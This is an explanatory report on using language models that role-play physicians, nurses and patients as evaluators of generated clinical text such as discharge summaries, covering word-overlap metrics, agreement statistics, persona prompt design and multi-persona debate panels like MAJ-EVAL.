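# Role-played clinician and patient personas as evaluators of generated text

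## Why generated clinical text needs raters, and what a persona evaluator is

A persona evaluator is a large language model that judges a text in the role of a particular kind of person, such as a physician, a nurse or a patient. Researchers build these evaluators because language models now write clinical documents, which need to be checked. One such document is the discharge summary, which tells whoever cares for a patient next what happened in hospital and what should happen now. *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* links the summary's quality to medication safety, follow-up and the risk of readmission within 30 days. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* (Mehri, Nadalini and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the university hospital in Groningen, a tool inside the record system drafts the account of the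 stay and the physician edits it.

Suppose a woman comes into hospital injecting fondaparinux, an anti-clotting drug, and goes home on apixaban, a tablet with the same purpose. A model drafts her summary and writes "started on apixaban". The phrase is fluent and, taken alone, true, but it omits the switch from one drug to the other. This patient is invented, but *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (Grolleau, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2026) describes a model-written summary that made the same error with these two drugs.

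A physician would want to know that there was a switch, and why. The next doctor's decision depends on whether the patient developed a clot despite the injections or merely disliked needles. A nurse would look for the times of the last injection and the first tablet, and would check that the old drug is off the list the community team uses. The patient needs to know, in words she can follow, whether to throw away the syringes in her bathroom, what sort of bleeding should worry her and whom to call. A draft may serve one of these readers well and fail the other two. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) make the same observation about care providers, family caregivers and patients in *Multi-Agent-as-Judge*. People with a real interest in a text are its stakeholders.

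Such omissions occur in practice. Mehri and colleagues had clinicians compare 292 model-written summaries with the physicians' own, without knowing which was which. Both sets had a median total score of 14 out of 15. Yet both reviewers trusted the physician's version in 95.5% of cases and the model's in 85.3%, and 20 of the model's summaries scored 2 or less out of 5 for completeness. Of those 20, ten lacked the clinical course, nine the management plan and five medication details. The reviewers noticed no invented content, but they didn't have access to the full record, and without it a false statement that fits the rest of a summary is hard to catch.

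### What word-overlap scores miss

The easiest way to check generated text is with an automatic score, which needs no reader. ROUGE, a family of scores from research on automatic summarisation, counts the words or short runs of words that a draft shares with a reference text, normally one that a person wrote. *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, a study of physician letters in radiation oncology, explains that the score ranges from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning the draft is closer to the reference.

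ROUGE-1 can score a dangerous error above a correct paraphrase. This single-word version of ROUGE is twice the number of words a draft shares with a reference, divided by the combined length of the two. If the reference phrase is "no evidence of bleeding at discharge", a draft with "evidence of bleeding at discharge" shares five words with it and scores 0.91, despite reversing its meaning. "The patient was not bleeding when she left" is correct but scores 0.14 because it shares only one word.

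Whole notes show the same weakness. In *Objectify, Don't Delete*, Gupta, Edakunni and colleagues (2026) introduced eleven kinds of defects, one at a time, into 40 reference notes of medical visits. An invented normal examination finding lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.016, and a wrong sex for the patient lowered it by 0.004. The largest fall, 0.030, came from a fault of style, rewriting the patient's main complaint as a narrative. Scores that compare a model's representations of meaning instead of exact words can also penalize superficial changes more than clinical errors. In *Beyond Fluency* (2026), a study of spine MRI reports, superficial changes of structure lowered BERTScore, one such score, by 11.5%, while a reversed negation lowered it by 6.6% and a swapped anatomical location by 5.3%.

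The reference summary is itself a doubtful target. Dua, Wolff and colleagues (2026), in *Discharge Summary Generation Is Not Just Summarization*, split physicians' summaries of 200 admissions into 33,522 separate facts. They used a language model to look for each fact in the earlier notes, and clinicians checked its decisions. Only 18.8% of the facts had support there. Many of the others may be correct, since physicians decide some things on the day of discharge and know others from the bedside, but a model that sees only the earlier notes would have to guess them. Yet ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words two texts have in common, tracked agreement on the unsupported facts (a correlation of 0.49 for one of the two models they tested first) far better than agreement on the supported ones (0.10). A higher score may therefore reflect lucky guesses.

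*DischargeSim* (2025) suggests that ROUGE-L may not identify the summaries patients understand best. LLaMA3.1-70B had the highest ROUGE-L in that benchmark, but GPT-5-mini's summaries led to the most correct answers on a comprehension test (83%). A model playing a patient took the test, so the result applies to real patients only if the model answers as they would.

### What human readers cost

Expert reading remains the standard for judging other evaluation methods, but it is slow. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians using a nine-item form took an average of ten minutes per summary, while a model using the same form took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents. At those rates, a thousand summaries would take a clinician about 167 hours and the model about six hours, at a cost of about 50 dollars for the model.

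One reader per text is seldom enough, because experts differ. Grolleau and colleagues asked seven physicians to check each of 60 summaries for three key facts, which took 1,260 decisions for the records of only 30 patients. *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* sought as many experts as possible but ended with four because of scheduling conflicts, limited availability and the mental effort of the work. Patients are also hard to use as raters, because many are unwell, their reading ability varies widely, and confidentiality prevents an investigator from simply giving one person's record to fifty others.

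### Judges, rubrics and personas

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, ranks or criticises a text, with or without an assigned role. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 134 healthcare studies that used LLM judges. Seven were from 2024, 81 from 2025 and 46 from the first two months of 2026.

Most judges work from a rubric, a written list of criteria and score levels. The nine-item form that Croxford and colleagues used, the PDSQI-9, is a rubric. *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) adapted it from an older form for physicians' own notes. The older form did not cover typical language model failures such as hallucination, the invention of unsupported content. A rater scores eight attributes of the summary from 1 to 5, such as accuracy, thoroughness, usefulness and succinctness, and marks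 whether it contains stigmatising language.

A persona prompt is the part of the instructions that tells the model whom to act as, such as "you are the community nurse who will visit this patient tomorrow". It specifies the kind of reader the score is supposed to hold for, while the rubric specifies what to score. An LLM judge with a persona prompt is a persona evaluator if its judgement is meant to stand in for that kind of person's. This excludes many prompts, such as "You are a careful and impartial evaluator", which does not describe a particular group of people whose judgements could be compared with the model's. Croxford and colleagues, by contrast, had some of their judges play primary care physicians, including an "Efficient Multitasker", and confer as a panel.

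Personas also serve two purposes other than evaluation. One is to answer questions as a certain person would. The model that took the comprehension test in *DischargeSim* did this, and its answers were data about the summary, not a judgment of it. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) likewise uses models to simulate patients' perspectives. The other purpose is conversation. In *Evaluating large language models as agents in the clinic*, Mehandru, Miao and colleagues (2024) proposed testing clinical systems in simulated clinics where models play the patients and physicians, based on the practical exams that medical students take. Their proposal still included a panel of human evaluators. A model that plays a patient in conversation is a simulated patient, and it counts as an evaluator only if it also judges what it was told.

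This report is about using personas to evaluate text, and the other two uses provide evidence about how well that works. If a model cannot answer questions as a patient with little schooling would, there is little reason to trust its judgment that such a patient will understand the letter. But answering realistically does not guarantee that a persona will evaluate text well. It might reproduce a nurse's survey opinions faithfully and still overlook the missing fondaparinux, because finding that error requires comparing the text with the record as well as taking a nurse's point of view.

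### Measuring agreement

The obvious way to compare a judge with a clinician is percent agreement, the share of texts on which they give the same answer. Suppose that, out of 100 notes, a clinician flags 10 as unsafe, a judge flags 5, and one note is flagged by both.

| | Judge: unsafe | Judge: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician: unsafe | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Clinician: safe | 4 | 86 | 90 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

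They agree on 1 + 86 = 87 of the 100 notes, or 87%, even though the judge missed nine of the ten unsafe notes. A judge that called every note safe would reach 90% agreement.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by luck, given how often each of them uses each label. With *p*ₒ for observed and *p*ₑ for chance agreement,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

*Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) defines chance agreement between two raters who answer yes or no as the probability that both say yes plus the probability that both say no, if they answer independently. In this example, that is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.86. Kappa is then (0.87 − 0.86) / (1 − 0.86), or about 0.07, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports 93.1% agreement with physicians on answers to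 questions from surgical patients. That is only six points higher than in the example, but kappa is 0.852 because the labels were more evenly spread, so chance would have produced much less of the agreement.

Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all ratings fall into one category, because chance agreement is then close to observed agreement and small differences change kappa greatly. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of summaries of court decisions, reports a kappa of −0.11 for two sets of ratings that matched exactly in 78.6% of cases and never differed by more than one point. A low kappa does not by itself show that a judge is bad, which is why *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement beside it.

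*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) goes further and argues that kappa is the wrong measure whenever the right answers are known. It recommends averaging the judge's accuracy on the unsafe items with its accuracy on the safe ones. The judge in the example is right on 10% of the unsafe notes (its recall) and 96% of the safe ones, which averages to 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The premise that the right answers are known is shaky in clinical rating, where the "right answer" is usually another clinician's opinion. But the advice to look at recall separately still seems convincing to me.

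 is sound either way. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, tested judges on errors in German patient letters, and the one that caught the most clinical errors, with a recall of 0.90, had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts.

Scores on a scale need other measures. Rank correlation (Spearman's rho or Kendall's tau) measures how closely two raters agree on the order of the texts, from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. Mean absolute error is the average distance between their scores, in points. If a judge gives every summary exactly one point more than the clinician does, the rank correlation is 1 but the mean absolute error is 1 point. Such a judge could be used to choose the better of two systems, but would be unsafe for deciding whether a summary meets a minimum score. Some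 studies instead report an intraclass correlation, which in its absolute-agreement form also falls when one rater consistently gives higher scores.

These numbers mean little without the human ceiling, which is the agreement that human raters reach with one another, or with themselves on a second reading. Grolleau and colleagues computed it by comparing each of their seven physicians with the majority of the other six, and the average kappa was 0.67. A model that scored 0.65 would be well short of perfect agreement but close to the average for those physicians. The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading, since a model can agree with the majority more closely than a single physician does, as their panel of models did.

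The ceiling set by human agreement also varies with the task and the size of the unit being rated. When a second clinician relabelled ten of the notes in the study by Gupta and colleagues, the two clinicians agreed on whether each note contained a hallucination. Their kappa was only 0.41 for which sentences were hallucinated and 0.61 for which facts the note had wrongly left out. The four experts in *A Multiagent Summarization and Auto-Evaluation Framework for Medical Text* still disagreed after discussion. When human agreement is this low, a model can match human raters and still be a poor guide to whether a particular sentence is false.

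The first test of a persona evaluator is whether the role changes its judgement, compared with the same model and rubric without the role. If it does, the second test is fidelity, or how closely the changed judgement resembles that of a real nurse or patient. Fidelity that is high enough for choosing between two drafts of a prompt may be far too low for sending out a discharge summary that nobody has read.

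## What goes into a persona prompt and what it changes

The shortest persona prompt is one sentence that names an occupation, such as "You are a nurse". The model has to fill in from its training whether this nurse works in intensive care or in a village practice, how experienced she is and what she looks for in a letter. The result will probably resemble the way nurses usually appear in text. Longer prompts supply some of these details, which the prompt writer can invent or take from documents or from one real person.

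### From one sentence to one person

In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) tested whether longer persona descriptions make models' opinions more varied, using descriptions of the same 20 people at four lengths. The shortest gave only an occupation, in one sentence. The second added name, age, race, gender and location, and the third added education, income, religion and politics, for a total of about 60 words. The longest added a biography of roughly 150 words. Seven models answered 100 opinion questions with each type of description and with none, and Yao measured how much the answers differed in meaning. For most models, the one-sentence occupation produced most of the gain in variety. The first set of added details reduced variety in three of the seven models, the second changed almost nothing, and the biography increased it modestly.

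Twenty simulated nurses can differ widely from one another and all be unlike real ones, so variety does not establish accuracy. But the result counts against the assumption that a longer description is always better, which *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) identifies as central to persona-based simulation.

A more detailed persona prompt adds a list of attributes to the role. For a patient, the list might give age, years of schooling, temperament and health literacy, which is the ability to find, understand and use health information. An investigator can then change one attribute and keep the others fixed. The model still has to infer how each attribute affects the way the persona reads a letter, and it may rely on stereotypes to do so.

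Turning the list into a life story doesn't solve this. In *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026), one kind of persona lists only sex, age, education and income. For another kind, a model expands those fields into 120 to 150 words, adding details such as a name, hobbies, an occupation, a family and a most memorable experience. The second kind reads like a real person but contains no more information about anybody than the first. If such a persona cites a fear of needles when criticising a discharge letter, the model may have invented that fear.

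Drawing a persona's profile from documents provides evidence for some details the model would otherwise invent. *Beyond a Single Judge* (2026), which is about evaluating generated user interfaces, criticises personas that are only trait labels and instead grounds each persona's ratings in documented evidence. Chen, Lu and colleagues use research papers. For a community nurse, the documents could be handover guidelines or complaints about discharge letters. These would show what community nurses complain about, but the model must still infer how a nurse would weigh those complaints in a particular letter. Documents about a group also tend to describe what its members share, so the persona is still a typical nurse.

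The most specific grounding for a persona is one real person's interview or record. An interview can supply the person's reasons in their own words, and a record shows what they did. For a physician, a useful record might be her edits to earlier drafts of summaries. The model has less to invent, but it can still misread the source. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write a persona from an individual's behavioural record and infer 11 attributes, including age, education, religion and income, with confidence scores. High-confidence inferences were much more accurate (0.81 against 0.39 on one survey), so a persona that includes the uncertain ones can be wrong about the person it represents. Grounding a persona in one person also makes its fidelity easy to check, because the investigator can ask that person to rate the same letter.

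### Two prompts for one discharge note

Take again the invented patient who came into hospital injecting fondaparinux and went home on apixaban, with a draft note that says only "started on apixaban". A prompt for an emergency physician could read:

> *Role:* You are an emergency physician on a night shift. A woman who left hospital nine days ago has come in with a nosebleed that will not stop. You have only her discharge note.
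>
> *Task:* Judge whether the note contains what you need to treat her tonight.
>
> *Criteria:* (1) It names every blood thinner she takes, with the dose. (2) It names any blood thinner she stopped, with the date and the reason. (3) It gives her kidney function and her last blood count.
>
> *Answer format:* For each criterion, write "met" or "not met" and copy the words that decided it, or write "nothing in the note". End with a score from 1 (unsafe to rely on) to 5 (all I need).

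A prompt for a patient with little schooling could read:

> *Role:* You are 61 and left school at 14. You read slowly and skip words you do not know. Before you came into hospital you injected yourself every day, and there are still syringes in your bathroom.
>
> *Task:* Read the note as if a nurse had just handed it to you. Use only what is on the page.
>
> *Criteria:* You should be able to tell (1) which medicines to take tonight, (2) what to do with the syringes, and (3) what sort of bleeding is dangerous and whom to call.
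>
> *Answer format:* For each point, write what you would do, in your own words, and then "sure" or "not sure". List every word you did not understand.

Both prompts should reveal that the note omits the switch from fondaparinux injections to the tablet. The note fails the physician's second criterion because it never mentions fondaparinux, and it doesn't tell the patient what to do with the syringes. The patient prompt asks for actions because an investigator can check them. If the model answers "take the tablet and carry on with the injections", the note has failed, even if the model might have rated it as clear.

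Neither prompt includes the hospital record, so the model cannot check in either persona whether a fluent statement in the note is false. The instruction to "use only what is on the page" also cannot remove what the model has already learned about apixaban; it can only direct the model to ignore it.

The prompt in *DischargeBench* (2026) has the same four parts. It casts the judge as an experienced hospital physician auditing what an AI system told a patient at discharge, and asks it to judge each clinical claim separately. The first criterion is whether the discharge note supports the claim, conflicts with it or does not address it, and the judge must quote the supporting or conflicting words. The second is whether the claim is good medicine for this patient. One of the prompt's examples shows why it separates the two criteria. Advice to take ibuprofen may not conflict with the note, but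 it is harmful to a patient on a blood thinner. Conversely, advice to call about a fever can be correct even if the note never mentions fever.

### Role and rubric

The emergency physician's prompt combines a role with a rubric that states what the note must contain. Those criteria remain explicit if we delete the role. A role alone leaves them implicit, so the model has to decide what an emergency physician would want, and it may decide differently from one note to the next. A role can cover problems that nobody thought to list, such as a missing penicillin allergy. But when a judge with only a role doesn't mention allergies, we can't tell whether it checked them and found no problem or never looked.

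Judge prompts for clinical text combine a role and scoring instructions in different proportions. *AgenticSum* (2026) gives its judge no clinician role. The judge scores summaries from 1 to 5 for hallucination, factual consistency, completeness and coherence, using only the source document and no outside medical knowledge. Under that rule, a sensible warning that is absent from the source would count as unsupported, whatever role the judge was given. *DischargeSim* calls its judge only an "expert evaluator" and adds that most summaries should score between 2.5 and 3.8, which sets the judge's strictness more directly than calling it "demanding" would. In *DischargeBench*, the physician's point of view comes at least as much from the criterion about good medicine as from the prompt's opening sentence.

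Spelling out the criteria in the prompt helps only a little, and not with every model. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluator* (2025), gave model judges three prompts of increasing detail. The first asked for a quality score from 1 to 5, the second added the name of a criterion, such as "logicality", and the third added a definition and a description of each score. Across eight data sets, GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with human scores rose from 0.41 to 0.47 when the prompt named the criterion, and stayed at 0.47 with the full rubric. The small model Llama 3 8B gained more from the full rubric (0.29 to 0.35), while Phi-3 did worse with it (0.37 to 0.33).

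The full rubric was most useful on data sets of stories and step-by-step reasoning, some of which had unusual criteria. The models tested are now old, and a current judge may need even less help with a familiar quality such as coherence. But whether a letter explains a change of blood thinner is a much more specific criterion than coherence, so stating it probably matters more.

RAND, an American research organisation, has tested whether a more elaborate presentation of the criteria improves the scores. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five methods:

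- A single rubric puts the instructions, the scale and the text into one prompt.
- Metaprompting first has a model rewrite the rubric, adding decision rules, examples and an invented expert persona.
- The list of items asks about one required element at a time, scores each 0 or 1 and adds up the results.
- Criteria decomposition has a model split the rubric into smaller criteria, which then receive weights.
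- Prompt optimisation uses a program called DSPy to search for the wording that gives the smallest error on artificial examples.

The methods were tested on human-graded school essays, answers to harmful requests (the HarmBench test), answers about biology techniques, and logs of AI agents trying to order DNA. The table shows GPT-4.1's mean absolute error against the human grades, rescaled so that the four tests are comparable. Lower is better, and a dash marks a combination that was not reported.

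| Method | Essays | HarmBench | Biology answers | DNA orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single rubric | 0.134 | 0.098 | 0.120 | 0.038 |
| Metaprompting | 0.131 | 0.436 | 0.129 | 0.133 |
| List of items | – | – | 0.144 | 0.086 |
| Criteria decomposition | 0.136 | 0.235 | – | – |
| Prompt optimisation | 0.202 | 0.469 | 0.122 | 0.188 |

The single rubric was best on three tests and nearly tied for best on the fourth. The main exception among the other models was that weaker ones did better on the biology answers when they took one item at a time. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155.

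Metaprompting is the method closest to a persona prompt. For the essays, it produced "Dr. Elena Vargas", an assessment specialist with a doctorate in applied linguistics and ten years of experience designing rubrics. The rewritten rubric changed GPT-4.1's error on the essays by only 0.003, but on HarmBench metaprompting more than quadrupled the error. We can't attribute that increase to the persona, because the rewriting also changed the rules, the examples and the answer format. Four of the five models also had a HarmBench error of 0.436 or 0.437, which looks more like a faulty rubric pushing them towards the same score than the effect of an expert's point of view. None of the texts were clinical, but the comparison gives no reason to expect invented credentials to make a judge more accurate.

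### What an expert role changes by itself

Two studies from 2026 isolated the effect of a role on models that write answers by keeping the task the same with and without the role. The first, *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 questions in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. The model answered each question without a role, as a generic expert, and in a role, such as cardiologist or corporate lawyer, that one of two automatic methods picked from a set of 38. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers without information about which prompt had produced them.

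The average scores ranged only from 4.35 to 4.39 out of 5. But with the better method of picking roles, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Roles did best on requests for advice and on medical and psychological questions, while answers without a role did better on requests for an explanation. The answers with specialised roles were also longer and often contained more caveats and technical terms. A model judge may give higher scores for these features because they look expert. Since no human scored the answers, the study is better evidence of apparent expertise than of real expertise.

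In the second study, *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected requests from real chat logs in which users had assigned the model a role. They gave eight models each request with and without the role. The role raised expert depth by 18 to 20 percentage points of the scale in four Qwen models, by 8 in GPT-5.4 and by 11 in Gemini 3 Flash. It barely changed depth in Llama 3.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three human annotators agreed well with the model judge about depth, which makes this result firmer than Xiao and colleagues' result.

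However, the models followed instructions less reliably. Both versions contained requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit or a forbidden word, and the share of answers that met all of them fell by 17 to 30 percentage points in every model. Longer answers did not explain the fall.

The evidence on fabrication is weaker. Ji and colleagues counted unsupported specifics, such as statistics, citations and named institutions, without checking whether they were false. Scores for avoiding them dropped in six of the eight models, but never by more than 2.5 points, and the difference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for length. A role seems to increase fabrication mainly by making the text longer.

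The models in both studies wrote answers and did not judge any, so applying the results to evaluators is an inference. If the results carry over, a physician persona's criticism will sound more expert than a plain judge's without necessarily being more correct. The loss of instruction following would matter most, because a rubric is a set of instructions, and a judge that departs from it no longer measures what the investigator chose. But a judge that returns three labels and a number has much less room to elaborate than a model writing an essay. Asking the judge to copy out its evidence, as *DischargeBench* does, also makes some invented criticisms easy to catch.

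Studies that gave roles to judges suggest the effect depends heavily on the model. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had small models decide whether an answer was correct, given a reference answer, while playing six roles that included a strict, a lenient and a safety-minded judge. When Qwen3-14B gave quick verdicts, its accuracy differed by only 0.08 points between the best and worst roles. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 86.8% without a role to 76.6% as a lenient judge. Phi-4-mini, when it reasoned at length, fell from 87.6% to 75.7% as a strict judge. The reference answer left little room for judgment, so roles may matter more when the question is whether a letter is good enough. Describing a patient as "anxious" or "easy-going" in that setting might only make the judge stricter or more lenient, not more like a patient.

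In *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*, Mohtadi, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) studied a more subjective task, rating how relevant a document is to a web search. They added "You are acting as" and a persona to the start of an otherwise fixed judge prompt, and compared the ratings with human ones. The personas mostly made judges somewhat stricter or more lenient. With larger models, the ranking of the search systems stayed close to the ranking from human ratings. Such shifts matter little for choosing between two systems, but they can change which texts pass a minimum score.

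Personas did not consistently improve agreement with the human ratings. GPT-4o's agreement fell under all eight personas, on both collections of searches. Qwen2.5-72B's agreement rose under seven of the eight on one collection, but the largest gain came from personas that the researchers had chosen to be unrelated to the search. For a question about school testing, one such persona was a list of purchasing skills, including vendor negotiation and inventory forecasting. If "You are a nurse" brings a judge's ratings closer to those of real nurses, the improvement may therefore have nothing to do with nursing. An investigator can test this by running the same rubric with an unrelated persona, such as "You are a purchasing manager", and comparing the results.

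## Panels of personas that debate and combine their scores

A judge in one role can represent only one kind of reader. An investigator can have physician, nurse and patient personas judge the same discharge note, but must then combine their judgements into one decision. The simplest way is to count votes or average the scores. In a more elaborate method, which researchers call debate, the personas read one another's criticism and revise their scores before the investigator combines them.

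### From voting readers to debating referees

Early work on such panels used news articles. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Diverse Role-Players for Summarization Evaluation*, had GPT-3 compare pairs of news summaries in several roles. They wrote three roles themselves: the general public, a critic who checks the wording, and a news author who checks the summary against the article. The model invented four more for each article, based on its likely readers. For a report on Amber Heard's first interview after her defamation trial with Johnny Depp, these included fans of each. The roles did not respond to one another. In each role the model gave a reason and voted for one summary, and the method added up the votes, weighted by the model's confidence.

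The resulting scores had an average correlation of 0.76 with human judgements on three sets of summaries, against 0.64 for the same model without roles. Leaving out the invented readers lowered the correlation to 0.71. But the human judges had rated the summaries for general quality, and no real Depp fans were asked whether they preferred the summary that the "Depp fan" persona chose.

*ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added debate. Its agents (copies of one model, each with its own role) take turns to comment, and each sees what the others have written. The final result is a majority vote when the agents choose between two answers and an average when they give scores. On 80 open-ended questions, ChatGPT alone agreed with the majority of three human annotators 53.8% of the time. Two agents with the same neutral role also reached 53.8%, while two with different roles reached 60.0%.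 With GPT-4 the gain was smaller, from 61.3% to 63.8%. More rounds of discussion brought no clear improvement, and accuracy fell when the panel grew from four roles to five.

On 80 questions, those gains amount to five more correct choices for ChatGPT and two for GPT-4. The roles also did not fit the questions well. Chan and colleagues based them on those of Wu and colleagues, and the prompt for the general public still described someone looking for "updates on the investigation", although the questions were about topics like coping with stress. If different roles helped, it was probably not because one of them resembled the public.

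### How MAJ-EVAL builds and runs a panel

Chen and colleagues object that hand-written roles are arbitrary. When one researcher's "teacher" checks grammar and another's judges whether the text keeps pupils engaged, the results can't be compared. Chen and colleagues' system, MAJ-EVAL, takes its roles from published research instead. They released it as a preprint in 2025 and published it at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

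The investigator first chooses a few papers about the stakeholders in the task. For summaries of medical literature, Chen and colleagues chose one paper on how clinicians use published studies to check an AI system's suggestions and another on the uses and harms of language models in systematic reviews. A model extracts from each paper the stakeholders, their views on the task, and the passage that supports each view. One extracted view was that clinicians want evidence from patients who resemble their own in age, other illnesses and genetic factors. The model then groups similar stakeholders and removes duplicate views, but keeps differing ones.

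Each remaining view becomes the evaluation criterion of one persona, so a group such as "clinicians" consists of several personas with the same profession but different priorities. A persona has five parts: demographic details, the criterion, a specialty, psychological traits and social relationships. For example, "Dr. Sarah Thompson" is a 39-year-old specialist in internal medicine who works in an emergency ward in San Francisco. Her criterion is whether evidence accounts for the patient's characteristics. She has experience with rare genetic disorders, is cautious and attentive to detail, and often works with clinical librarians. The criterion comes from a paper, but the model invents most of the rest.

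Every persona first scores the text alone. The personas then debate only within their own group, so clinicians argue only with other clinicians. A coordinating model picks each speaker, favouring personas with unresolved disagreements or points that nobody has addressed. A speaker can criticise earlier comments and either change or keep its own score. It leaves the debate by stating that it has no more comments and giving a final score. At the end, the system averages the groups' final scores and summarises where the personas agreed and disagreed.

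Chen and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one text at about $0.42 with two papers and four groups. By their token counts, roughly half of that pays for building the personas, which happens once, so each further text would cost about $0.22. That is more than four times the $0.05 that Croxford and colleagues reported for a single judge.

### How well MAJ-EVAL matched expert ratings

Chen and colleagues tested MAJ-EVAL on 70 question-answer pairs that GPT-4 wrote for reading stories with children aged 3 to 6, and on 102 model-written summaries of medical literature. They compared it with ROUGE-L, BERTScore, ChatEval and G-Eval, in which a single judge follows a list of evaluation steps. The table gives Spearman rank correlations with human ratings. G-Eval, ChatEval and MAJ-EVAL all use Claude 3.7 Sonnet here, so differences between them do not come from the model.

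| Criterion | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | G-Eval | ChatEval | MAJ-EVAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Children's stories** | | | | | |
| Overall quality | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Grammar | 0.32 | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Answer fits question | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.45 |
| Starts from story, adds knowledge | −0.08 | −0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| Suitable for young children | 0.08 | −0.01 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
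| **Medical summaries** | | | | | |
| Overall quality | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Fluency | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Population, treatment and outcome | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Direction of effect | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| Strength of evidence | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

MAJ-EVAL did clearly better on the stories, except on grammar, but its lead over a single judge on the medical summaries was small. With 102 texts, a 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.34 runs from roughly 0.16 to 0.50, so a different sample could easily reverse a difference of 0.05. BERTScore did slightly better than the Claude panel on whether a summary had the right population, treatment and outcome, and G-Eval with GPT-4 did better still (0.31). BERTScore also beat the Claude panel on fluency, although a MAJ-EVAL panel using Qwen3-235B had the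 highest correlation (0.34).

Chen and colleagues suggest that MAJ-EVAL did poorly on grammar because its personas focus more on education. Another explanation is that the story ratings left few differences in grammar for any judge to detect. In *StorySparkQA* (2023), the source of those ratings, experts gave GPT-4's pairs an average of 4.87 out of 5 for grammar. The medical ratings have a different weakness, which is low agreement between annotators. In *Automated Metrics for Medical Multi-Document Summarization Disagree with Human Evaluations* (2023), Wang, Otmakhova and colleagues had two annotators rate some of the summaries independently. Kappa was only 0.33 for whether a summary had the right population and 0.24 for the right outcome. When agreement is that low, a weak correlation may reflect noise in the ratings as much as a poor judge.

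The comparison with ChatEval also looks unfair. ChatEval's prompt asks its agents to compare two answers, but in the sample outputs that Chen and colleagues print, the second answer was empty, and both agents spent part of their comments pointing this out. ChatEval's low correlations are therefore weak evidence against panels with generic roles.

Chen and colleagues also replaced the detailed personas with one-sentence roles, such as a preschool teacher who often reads to her students. This made little difference for the stories. The correlation for overall quality was 0.43 with simple roles and 0.47 with detailed personas when Claude was the judge, and 0.42 and 0.43 with Qwen. For the medical summaries, detailed personas raised the correlation from 0.30 to about 0.40 with Claude and from 0.24 to 0.39 with Qwen. The results may differ because "preschool teacher" implies most of what matters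 in a question for small children, while "clinician" doesn't specify what to look for in a literature review. But the detailed personas added criteria as well as biographies, and the criteria alone may explain the improvement.

### What the debate added

The debate raised the correlation with human ratings in 15 of the 20 stakeholder groups across both models. Chen and colleagues measured agreement within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but can handle more than two raters. With Claude, agreement rose in all 11 groups, for example from 0.61 to 0.86 among the medical researchers. With Qwen, it fell in eight groups and stayed the same in the ninth. At least four of the 15 groups that improved must therefore have been Qwen groups, so increased agreement within groups does not explain all the gains.

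A second look at the text might have helped even without a discussion, but the study didn't test this. The groups that got worse are also hard to interpret. The language researchers in the story task moved away from the human ratings because their debate brought in new considerations, such as the richness of the vocabulary. Chen and colleagues think this enriched the evaluation. They may be right, but if both closer and weaker agreement with experts count in favour of debate, the correlations can't show whether debate works.

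The written comments are sometimes more useful than the score because they can show a person revising the text what to fix. One medical summary stated that oxygen therapy may improve exercise performance in people with a chronic lung disease. The panel of medical researcher personas noted that the summary did not distinguish patients whose blood oxygen falls from those whose blood oxygen does not, a distinction the reference summary makes.

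### Whose ratings the panel reproduced

The panels included personas of parents, children and "public health consumers", but the human ratings came from other people. In *StorySparkQA*, the raters were four education experts. The annotators in the study by Wang and colleagues had undergraduate training in biomedicine and were neither clinicians nor patients. Nobody compared the parent and child personas with real parents and children. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that few data sets contain ratings from several kinds of stakeholders.

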